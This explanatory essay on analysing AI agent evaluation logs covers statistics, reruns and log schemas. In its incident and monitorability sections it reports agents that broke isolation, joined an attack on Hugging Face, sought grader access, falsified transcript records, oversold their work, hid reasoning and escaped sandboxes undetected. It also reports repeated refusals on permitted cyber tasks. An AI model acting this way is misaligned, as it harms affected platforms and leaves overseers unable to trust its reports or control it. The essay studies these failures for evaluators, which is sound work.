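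The model names are inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 appears as `anthropic/claude-opus-4-6`, `vertex_ai/claude-opus-4-6` and `aurora-01-21`, and a search for "opus" would miss the last one. Willison's query for the best submission per model returned 20 rows for what seem to be 13 models. One submission, Crux, has Claude Opus 4.6 in its title but Claude Sonnet 4 in its configuration, and the database doesn't contain the information needed to tell which is right. The import script keeps only the first model name it finds for each submission, so a submission that used two models would appear to have used one.

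The costs are unreliable too. The agent Mux with GPT-5.3-Codex has a total cost of $0.00 for 236 passing runs, which Willison attributes to a reporting problem. His query excluded costs of exactly zero, so the recorded amounts must be tiny positive numbers.

Missing scores can change a ranking. Crux passed 272 of 445 runs, or 61%, but 39 of its runs apparently have no reward. SQL's `AVG` function skips empty values, so Crux's average reward is 0.67, calculated over the other 406 runs. Ranking by average reward therefore puts Crux just above Mux with Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 24 more runs.

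### Refusals in 6,390 cyber runs

In a 2025 case study by Wynne and Ududec, the UK AI Security Institute combined counts with a reading of the logs. Nine models from two developers attempted each of 71 private hacking challenges ten times, for 6,390 runs. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once.

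The researchers first read some failed transcripts, then measured the length and composition of all of them. About 30% of the runs by one model, labelled B4 in the study, were around 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which it usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. Since the harness set no limit on submissions, the model could keep refusing until it ran out of tokens. It called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt.

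Keyword searches found a refusal in 10% of another model's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. Other models stopped working on tasks without openly refusing. The agents were supposed to call a tool on every turn, but two did so on less than half of their turns, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 check messages from a subset of the runs for softer refusals. Checking one message at a time was more reliable than giving the model a whole transcript. They only spot-checked the results, so the counts of openly worded refusals are more reliable than the rates for giving up.

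The UK AI Security Institute says it is unclear whether fixing these problems would have let the models solve more challenges. For B4, the effect depends partly on how the refusals were spread across challenges. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. If it makes ten attempts without refusing, its chance of solving the challenge at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. If it refuses on three of the ten, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%, a modest loss. But an overall refusal rate of 30% could also mean that the model refused every attempt at some challenges, which would reduce its chance of solving those to zero.

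### A lower score and more timeouts

Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. Both models used the same scaffold, but the newer one timed out in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%, according to *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on the recruitment pages of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The profile attributes the regression to timeouts rather than performance.

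Using the same scaffold for both models rules out scaffold differences as an explanation for their different results. Transluce describes using a query to select the runs in which the newer model did worse, then reading and comparing a successful and a failed run on the same task, so that differences between tasks don't distort the comparison. However, on some of the selected tasks, the newer model will have done worse only by chance.

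The two timeout rates differ by 20 points. If a share *q* of the extra timeouts would have become passes with more time, they account for 20 × *q* points of the score. To explain the whole 6.5-point gap, *q* must be 6.5/20, or about a third. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the timeout rates, because a slow agent may also be stuck. In Willison's database, two agents using GPT-5.3-Codex had almost the same number of timeouts (90 and 92), but one passed 332 runs and the other 288.

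Comparing only the runs that finished could also mislead. The model that times out more often would be judged on fewer and probably easier runs, which could make it look better than it is. A direct test would be to give both models more time and check whether the gap closes.

A company that needs an answer within the time limit should count slowness as poor performance. But according to 3Blue1Brown, the benchmark's system prompt never mentioned the limit, so the agents had little reason to hurry. This problem has largely disappeared because Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never reach that limit.

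### Risk ratios and confounding

When a scanner has labelled a behaviour in some runs, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first computing how common it is among passes and failures, and then the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = pass rate of runs with the behaviour / pass rate of runs without it.

A ratio of 1 means that the two groups pass equally often, and 0.5 means that runs with the behaviour pass half as often. Suppose a scanner looks for agents that repeat a failed command:

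| Tasks | Runs with the behaviour that pass | Runs without it that pass | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Hard | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1.0 |
| All | 18 of 60 (30%) | 88 of 140 (63%) | 0.48 |

Over all runs, agents that repeat a failed command seem to pass about half as often as agents that don't. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the behaviour makes no difference to the pass rate. The overall comparison is misleading because 50 of the 60 runs with the behaviour are on hard tasks, compared with 40 of the 140 runs without it. Difficulty is a *confounder*, a factor related to both the behaviour and the outcome.

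Comparing passes with failures has the same weakness. In this example the behaviour occurs in 17% of the passing runs and 45% of the failing ones, even though it has no effect. Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons of failed and successful runs could include similar differences.

An analyst can correct the ratio by giving both groups the same mix of tasks. Easy tasks make up 110 of the 200 runs, or 55%, so the adjusted pass rate with the behaviour is

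0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 20% = 53%.

The calculation without the behaviour is identical, so the adjusted ratio is 1.0.

Sometimes the outcome influences the behaviour instead. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to come from successful runs. A correct answer ended the run, while a failing agent could continue until it ran out of tokens, so this pattern doesn't mean that shorter runs would succeed more often. Willison similarly found that passing runs averaged 423 seconds, while runs that had an error and did not pass averaged 1,504 seconds. Most of the latter had timed out.

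### How statistical models adjust

Two groups of tasks are easy to compare by hand, but a benchmark may have 89 tasks, 20 models and only a few attempts at each combination. For large samples, Kirgis and colleagues recommend mixed-effects regression or hierarchical Bayesian modelling. A simple mixed-effects model for runs that pass or fail is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × behaviour + task effect + model effect.

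Here *p* is the probability that the run passes, and "behaviour" is 1 if the scanner found the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The task effect is higher for easier tasks, and the model effect is higher for stronger models. The coefficient *b* measures the difference the behaviour makes between runs of comparable difficulty. In the example above, including a term for difficulty gives *b* = 0.

Such a model produces an *odds ratio*, not a risk ratio. The odds are passes divided by failures. In the pooled example, they are 18/42 with the behaviour and 88/52 without it, so the odds ratio is 0.25, while the risk ratio is 0.48. Reading the odds ratio as a risk ratio would greatly exaggerate the association.

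The model does not estimate each task's effect from that task's runs alone. It assumes that the effects come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly when there are few runs. Suppose that tasks have an average pass rate of 60% and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 30 points. On a simple linear scale, the weight on a task's own pass rate after *n* attempts is

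*w* = 0.09*n* / (0.09*n* + 0.15),

where 0.09 is the variance between tasks and 0.15 is the average variance between attempts at the same task. After five passes in five attempts, *w* is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 60% = 90%. After one pass in one attempt, it is only 75%. This prevents one lucky run from making a task look trivial.

However, the same mechanism can leave some confounding. If each task has few attempts, the model underestimates how hard the hardest tasks are and attributes part of their difficulty to the behaviour. Analysts can reduce this by adding a term for the share of each task's runs that show the behaviour.

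A hierarchical Bayesian model can have the same structure, but the analyst also specifies a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, and the data then update these priors. The effect of the behaviour can differ between AI models, but the effects all come from a common distribution, so the estimate for an AI model with only 20 runs also uses information from the other models' runs. The result is a range of plausible values for each effect, with their probabilities.

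Neither method can adjust for something the log does not record, such as an agent's misunderstanding of a bug. That misunderstanding may cause the agent both to repeat a failed command and to fail the task. Preventing the repetition would then not help, but the statistical model would still show an association between repetition and failure, even among runs of the same task by the same AI model. Adjusting for too much also causes errors. An analyst who wants to know whether slowness lowers scores should not adjust for timeouts, because timeouts are how slowness lowers them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

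### Following a plan and being given one

Software agents often receive a plan in their prompt. An analyst can ask whether agents that follow the plan do better, or whether giving them the plan helps. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines both questions using 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, with four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The scaffold does not enforce any of them.

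The researchers assigned the agent's actions to phases and gave each run a compliance score from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, order is the share that first occur in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits has covered two of four planned phases, so its coverage is 0.5. Its order is also 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

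The table shows average compliance under the standard plan on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Success rate | All tasks (resolved / unresolved) | Hard tasks (resolved / unresolved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.92 |

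These averages only weakly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that following the plan helps every agent. The differences over all tasks are small, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly less closely in the runs it resolved. The opposite was true on hard tasks, so a single average for the model combines two opposite associations and can't show either one.

Pooling the models would also exaggerate the association between compliance and success. If each model had 500 runs, average compliance would be about 0.82 for resolved runs and 0.79 for unresolved ones. That gap is roughly twice the average gap within models, largely because Devstral-small has both the highest compliance and the highest success rate.

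Changing the prompt and rerunning the agents on the same tasks gives better evidence. Besides the standard plan, Liu and colleagues tested seven variations, including no plan, a plan without the reproduction phase, a reordered plan and a reminder of the plan every five steps. Success fell when they removed the plan, and fell further when they gave the agents a poor one. Reminders reduced plan violations and raised success. Adding sensible phases, such as running the existing tests first, sometimes made the results worse.

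This experiment shows that the instruction affects success, but not that it does so because the agent follows it. Removing a phase from the plan lowered success even when the agent usually ignored that phase. The text of the plan must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by changing how the agent approaches the remaining phases.

### Fixing the fault and running again

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of log analysis leading to such an experiment. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of its runs on InterCode, with five attempts at each of 79 tasks. The researchers used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck and noticed that it often called programs that were not installed. After they changed the environment and reran the benchmark, the solve rate rose to 78%.

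The increase is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two changes could have contributed to it. According to their full report, Meng and colleagues installed the missing packages and also enabled network access, and the agent could solve one task reliably only with the internet. In its announcement, Transluce attributed the increase to the packages alone. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a run with the packages and no network, and ideally one with the network and no packages.

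After the fix, GPT-4o still failed every attempt at 11 tasks. The researchers judged four of these to be broken or unsolvable in that setup. For the other seven, they resumed runs from saved snapshots of the agent's virtual machine after adding a hint or editing what the agent had written. Five succeeded. In one, the agent had found a file named "hidden" but not opened it, and it succeeded after a reminder.

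These interventions are close to the ideal test of a diagnosis, which Kapoor and colleagues considered infeasible for their own runs. But a single success after a hint is weak evidence, because the agent might also have succeeded if resumed without it. Some hints gave away part of the solution, so success after them shows how close the agent was but should not count towards its score.

Newer reruns use stricter controls. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 2026 experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. With no cap, 0.5% of runs ended in such errors, and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting.

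It would be natural to attribute the whole gain to the errors that disappeared, but the intermediate settings show otherwise:

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Down from 5.8% to 2.1% | No change beyond noise |
| From three times as much to no cap | Down another 1.6 points | Up almost 4 points |

Most of the runs that crashed under the strictest setting would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, the agent could use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large packages, so the score rose faster than the errors fell. An analyst who counted only crashes would have overestimated the benefit of raising the amount to that level and underestimated the benefit of raising it further. Counts of timeouts can mislead in the same way. Anthropic also recommends being sceptical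 of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match. The top four submissions in Willison's database were within 2.5 points of each other.

Other reruns test repairs to the tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the faults that Buchanan's team fixed in version 2.1 into three types. In nine tasks, something on the internet had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match the tests, such as a task that asked for one dialect of SQL and tested for another. Every task in the new version has been solved, whereas in Willison's database all 123 attempts to compile the game DOOM for an older type of processor had failed, 109 of them with timeouts.

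Version 2.1 changed many things at once, so the overall rise in scores does not show which type of fault mattered most. The results for each task are more informative, and the largest gains were on tasks with these faults.

### What a fair rerun needs from the log

A rerun is fair if the suspected cause is the only thing that differs between the two sets of runs. The log therefore has to contain enough detail to recreate everything else:

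| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A label such as `aurora-01-21` may mean nothing to another evaluator |
| Scaffold version and full prompts | Changing the plan in a prompt changes the success rate |
| Container image, package versions and network access | Differences in any of these can make a task impossible |
| Guaranteed resources and the limit at which a container stops | Two systems can enforce the same recommendation differently |
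| Time limit and the start and end of each run | A slow connection to the model can turn a pass into a timeout |
| Score and error for every attempt | Omitting failed or unscored attempts changes the average |

Old runs may be a poor baseline even when their logs are complete. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Providers can also change or withdraw a model. The safest design is to run the original and the corrected version again during the same period, alternating between them.

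The evaluator should also rerun all the tasks, or at least choose which ones to rerun without looking at the original scores. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and fails about 50 of them. If the evaluator applies a useless fix and reruns only those 50, about 25 will pass, and the fix will seem to have corrected half the failures. Rerunning both versions on all 100 tasks would give about 50 passes for each version.

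Some corrections do not require new runs. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show whether a change requires them. If the agent's environment changes, such as through a new prompt or a longer time limit, evaluators need to run the agents again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the existing attempts. Changes to documentation leave the old results valid.

To test a diagnosis by resuming a run partway through, the evaluator also needs a snapshot of the files, running programs and conversation at that point. In a run on Cybench, Meng and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer in a configuration file mistakenly left in its environment. After they removed the answer from the tool's output, the model failed in all ten further tries. This is good evidence that the leak mattered, although ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to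 about 26%. For comparison, they could have resumed ten more runs from the same point with the answer left in, to see how often the model succeeded with the leak. The same control is necessary when an AI agent chooses and launches the reruns.

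## What logs have shown about incidents and ordinary use

Evaluators usually cannot rerun an incident the way they can rerun a benchmark task. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark communicated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of these agents, so outside investigators could not test it and had to work from the records.

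### The records METR received

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. One of their two main sources was a copy of the message board the agents had improvised, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, so their number is a poor measure of how much the agents communicated. After reassembling the fragments, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The second source was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning.

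OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, so they were unsuitable for counting participants. For the last visit, OpenAI searched the benchmark runs from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address. This search found 1,196 transcripts and did not depend on whether the agent had joined the attack.

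To check that the final set was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for their authors. The agent found the exact action that produced the message for 93 of them and the probable author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it because many have gaps or end early. The 93 exact matches in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

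### Counting participants and inferring motives

The count of about 1,200 communicating agents closely matches the number of transcripts that contained the board's address. A text search cannot determine which agents joined the attack, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the model read them one context window at a time, listing the entries that showed the behaviour and rating their importance from 1 to 5. This search, one of 12 of its kind, identified about 700 participants. The definition of participation was broad and included preparatory steps, and some agents may have taken part only briefly.

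False alarms distort this count less than they would for a rare behaviour, because more than half of the agents were flagged. They can still add up over many windows, as they do over chunks. If the reader flagged every participant but also wrongly flagged 18% of the uninvolved agents, the true number of participants would be about 590.

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive they found. They tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the benchmark's scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. At least 86 agents had both of the first two tags, so these counts don't show which motive mattered more. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

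These figures weakly support METR's view that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR considers the two motives hard to separate and did not have time to inspect the labels closely. Agents that joined earlier or later may also have had different reasons.

The evidence that agents hardly ever thought of warning a person is stronger. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases of an agent considering it, and none of those agents warned anyone. Even if the search missed half of the cases, fewer than 1% of the agents considered it.

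GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

### What an incident demands of a schema

Inspect's spans can link an agent to a subagent within one run. The agents in this incident were in separate runs that should have had no contact, so no field linked them. METR had to match messages on the board with the actions that wrote and read them.

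A schema for such cases could have one table with a row for each message, giving its sender, channel and time, and another with a row for each time a run read a message. The second table is necessary because hundreds of agents can read the same message. The harness should supply the identifiers, because agents on the board chose their own names and one accidentally posted under another agent's name.

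Investigators also need a shared clock to put events from different runs in order. METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators looked for places where a tool had returned the current time and estimated the times in between by counting messages. If an agent saw 14:00 at message 100 and 15:00 at message 160, this method would put message 130 at 14:30. But if the first step after message 100 took 50 minutes and the remaining steps took equal time, the real time was about 14:55. The estimates were accurate in most of METR's checks, but an error of 25 minutes could reverse the order of two discoveries and make the agent that copied an idea look like its inventor. Inspect avoids this problem by giving every event a timestamp.

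Messages outside the intended channels are harder to record, because developers cannot define an event type for a channel they did not foresee. The board survived because the agents had used a shared service that kept their entries. Evaluators should therefore save the logs of every service that more than one agent can write to. These logs would still miss some communication, since agents also exchanged files through outside services.

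The copies should be stored where the agents can't access them. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough access that they could probably have deleted messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did. However, at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain tool calls that agents falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

The agents wanted to falsify these records because they believed a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a grader. An agent that expects its log to be analyzed can therefore have a reason to tamper with it, and a recorded command is weaker evidence when the agent could have altered the record. An analyst could check for discrepancies by comparing the log with an independent record from outside the agent's machine.

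An investigation also needs facts about the setup, including the conditions under which the incident occurred and the safeguards active at the time, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

Transluce looked for misbehaviour in about 8,600 transcripts of coding agents in ordinary use. Some came from its own staff's work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public dataset. According to the paper *SWE-chat*, an automated pipeline collects the dataset's sessions from open-source developers' public repositories.

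The study's main measure here is overselling, which occurs when an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. A false claim counts even if the agent later corrects it. Overselling is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. A second category covers agents that weakened checks on their own work.

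Transluce had Claude Fable draft the rubrics, then revised them after testing them on 100 random transcripts and a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the strongest argument against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge. This procedure mainly reduces false severe flags and does little to find cases the judge missed, so the severe rates may be too low.

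The intervals below are calculated from the published rates and sample sizes:

| Source | Transcripts judged for overselling | Any overselling | Severe overselling | 95% interval for severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% (about 86 cases) | 1.4–2.2% |
| Transluce's own use | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% (two to five cases) | At most about 0.3% |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain. Because the rates are rounded, the severe rate in SWE-chat could be anywhere from 13 to 33 times the rate in Transluce's own transcripts. Transluce's transcripts also have so few severe cases that nearly all of them could be false positives if the judge wrongly flagged one honest session in a thousand.

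The intervals also assume that sessions are independent, which is false if one user contributes many similar sessions. In the study's other category, almost half of the severe cases in SWE-chat came from a single user. If severe overselling is similarly concentrated, the interval for SWE-chat is too narrow.

The study does not establish why the two sources differ, but there are several plausible reasons:

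- **Models.** Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling analysis. The lowest rate of any overselling among the listed models was 17.4%, for Opus 4.7. That is based on only 46 sessions, but the low end of its interval, about 9%, is still above 5.7%. Different proportions of these models therefore probably cannot explain the whole gap, although other models might.
- **Tasks and supervision.** In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post that inspired the study's categories, the author suspects that using agents autonomously on tasks that are hard to check makes such behaviour more common and more visible. SWE-chat may contain more work of this kind.
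- **Session length.** If each progress report has a 2% chance of overselling, a session with five reports has a 10% chance of at least one case, and a session with 20 has a 33% chance. Longer sessions could therefore produce a large gap even if the agents were equally honest in each report.

Replaying the same tasks with different agents would separate some of these explanations, and Transluce recommends this for comparing models.

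### How these records differ from benchmark logs

Ordinary coding sessions usually lack the tests or expected answers that benchmarks have. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page describes a substitute, in which a judge reads the developer's next message to see whether the developer accepted the agent's work. This is a poor way to detect an agent overselling its work, because a developer who believes a false claim has no reason to object. Transluce also sometimes had to rely on users' reactions, and found them hard to interpret because some sessions ended early and some users withdrew their complaints.

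These rates come from selectively collected logs, so they may not hold more widely. SWE-chat excludes work in private repositories, where companies may have stricter review. Incident records are even more selective. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but the 700 participants were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in those experiments.

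Confidentiality makes the findings harder to check. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others, and outsiders cannot compare the paraphrases with the full transcripts. Outsiders can read the sessions in SWE-chat, but only because the developers' repositories were public.

Ordinary sessions are less artificial than tests. The agent works on a real project for a real user who wants the result, and nobody has planted a temptation. This matters more as models become better at recognizing tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

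That figure makes it hard to tell from the logs whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Out of 500 such runs, only about 20 would contain no stated suspicion, too few for a useful comparison with the other 480. Even in those 20, the model may have suspected a test without saying so. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests AI models, calls awareness that a model states in its reasoning "verbalized", and expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness.

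### The limits of written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal intentions that its answers hide. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer without directly grading the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain an intention to misbehave that the model has learned in training not to show in its answers.

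The Hugging Face incident fits this explanation. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but METR searched for evidence that they tried to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning. In this case, the reasoning may have been more trustworthy than some of the tool records.

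Analysts may not be able to rely on this for long. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes several of the tests.

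In one evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also plan a shortcut that never appears in its log.

The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These results show that models can omit content when instructed to, but the report has no data on how often they do so in ordinary use.

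Models may also describe their actions in misleading terms. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models that acknowledged their attempts to cheat often presented them as permitted. A search for admissions of wrongdoing would miss these cases.

An analyst also cannot safely ignore the reasoning and read only the actions. In another test that 凤凰网 describes, a monitor saw only the actions of models trying to leave a simulated sandbox. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs even with its safeguards turned off, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

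## AI agents that write the analysis and plan the next experiment

METR's investigators left much of the reading in the Hugging Face case to AI agents. A coding agent can take over more of the analysis by choosing the runs, writing the queries and the rubric, and reporting the results. In some systems it also changes the agent under study and runs it again. This saves time but makes it harder for a person to tell how the coding agent reached its conclusion.

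### From a question to a plan

A Docent user can type a question in plain English into a coding agent such as Claude Code. The coding agent has a set of instructions for using Docent, called a skill, and turns the question into a short Python script. For the date library, the core of the script might be:

```python
runs = client.query(COLLECTION,
    "SELECT id AS run FROM agent_runs "
    "WHERE metadata_json->>'task_id' = 'date-library'")
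copied = client.read(
    prompt_template=[runs.run.as_type("agent_run"), RUBRIC],
    model="openai/gpt-5.5", output_schema=SCHEMA)
print(copied.results)
```

The first call adds a DQL query and the second adds a reading step. As Transluce explains, each call only registers a step and returns a placeholder for its results. The reading refers to `runs.run`, so Docent can infer that the query has to run first. The last line uses the results, so the script then submits both steps as an analysis plan, and Docent runs them in order.

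This delay lets a person inspect the plan before paying for the model calls. Queries run by default, but readings can wait for approval, depending on a setting in the user's account that the script can override. A coding agent that writes `auto_approve=True` therefore approves its own readings. Transluce also advises users to turn on the coding agent's own auto-approval mode, so that it can run scripts without asking permission. The two settings are separate, but a user who turns on both may not see the plan until it has run. The plan still records the method, but the user can no longer correct it before the run.

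Docent reuses a step's stored results if its inputs and settings have not changed. In the earlier example with 100 summaries and one final grouping, changing the grouping prompt requires one new model call, while changing the summary prompt requires 101. Running the same script twice returns the same labels even if a fresh reading would give different ones, so an analyst can't measure a reader's consistency just by rerunning the script.

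Transluce calls the plan an audit trail because a reviewer can follow a claim in the final report back to the runs behind it. The trail is weakest between steps, when results return to the script as ordinary Python data. This lets the script use, for example, the categories from one reading as the allowed answers in the next, but it also lets the script discard results, for example 30 of 100, before the next step. The web interface shows the steps, so to catch this a reviewer would have to notice the smaller number or read the script.

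### The SWE-rebench demonstration

Transluce introduced analysis plans in June 2026 and illustrated them with a search for cheating on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can resolve recent pull requests from GitHub. The team asked Claude Code to score runs for potential cheating. Claude Code wrote a script that used a query to select 200 successful runs, then had GPT-5.5 read each one and judge it against a rubric for suspicious conduct.

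Before approving the reading, the user can check the full rubric, the place where Docent will insert each transcript, and the metadata the reader will receive. The results appear as a table. The user can ask the coding agent to sort it by suspiciousness, open the highest-scoring runs and read them. If the rubric flags harmless conduct, the user asks for a revision, and Docent repeats the 200 readings but not the query.

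Transluce reports that it found instances of cheating this way in about 15 minutes. The traces are public, so outsiders can check individual cases. The time is less informative because the tool's developer ran the demonstration on a question it chose. A new user with unfamiliar logs would probably take longer. The sample contained only successful runs, so it is suited to finding scores that agents did not earn, but not attempts at cheating that failed.

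### Which mistakes a plan exposes

Transluce attributes three kinds of mistakes to coding agents: they parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions, and cherry-pick examples to support a misleading story. A polished report can conceal all three. A plan makes many of them visible, though someone still has to look:

| Mistake | Example | Where a reviewer can find it | What the plan may not show |
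|---|---|---|---|
| Misparsed data | A query sorts scores as text and ranks 9 above 10 | The query and its table of results | A mistake in the script that imported the logs |
| Unjustified assumption | A query treats every completed run as a success | The query's conditions or the rubric | An assumption that the reviewer shares |
| Cherry-picking | A report describes the three most striking runs of 200 | The full table of readings | Other plans that gave a different answer |

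A query in Transluce's documentation illustrates the second mistake. It is titled "Success rate by environment", but it counts runs with the status "completed". This is correct if the status means that the agent solved the task. If it means only that the run ended, an agent that finishes every task with a wrong answer would have a success rate of 100%. To detect the error, a reader of the report would need to see the query and know the data.

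Cherry-picking is harder to rule out. A plan shows which runs the analysis included, but a coding agent can write ten plans and report only the one with the clearest result. A reviewer needs all ten, or at least a count of them, to judge how surprising that result is.

### Asking for measurements

Transluce recommends asking the coding agent for data rather than for confirmation of a hypothesis. For example, an analyst who suspects that a new model explores fewer files before editing should have a reader measure the exploration in each transcript separately, then compare the results on a chart. A language model asked to compare two traces is likely to describe a difference even if there is none. Transluce therefore considers direct comparisons useful for proposing hypotheses but not for validating them.

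An experiment with survey data supports this advice. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyze the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule for deciding what the estimates together implied.

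With the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, and roughly a fifth of them were statistically significant in the direction of the hypothesis. A selective report could therefore quote about ten results from an average run. A milder prompt, which only gave the agents a researcher's anti-immigration views, changed their methods but not their overall conclusions. The explicit request for confirmation did change the conclusions, but in only one of the two agents.

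An evaluator can apply Alizadeh and colleagues' safeguard to evaluation logs, which their study did not cover, by fixing the decision rule before the agent sees any results. For the question about exploration, the rule might be that the hypothesis counts as supported only if the new model reads fewer files on at least 60% of tasks. The coding agent then only has to supply the counts.

An evaluator can also test the agent that writes the analysis. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent usually looks at the data before deciding which analysis to report, but that its choices can be replayed, unlike a human researcher's. An evaluator could shuffle the model names among the runs of each task, which removes any real difference between the models, and have the agent analyze 20 such copies. If the agent reports a convincing difference in eight of them, there is little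 reason to trust its report on the real logs.

### Support for coding agents in Inspect

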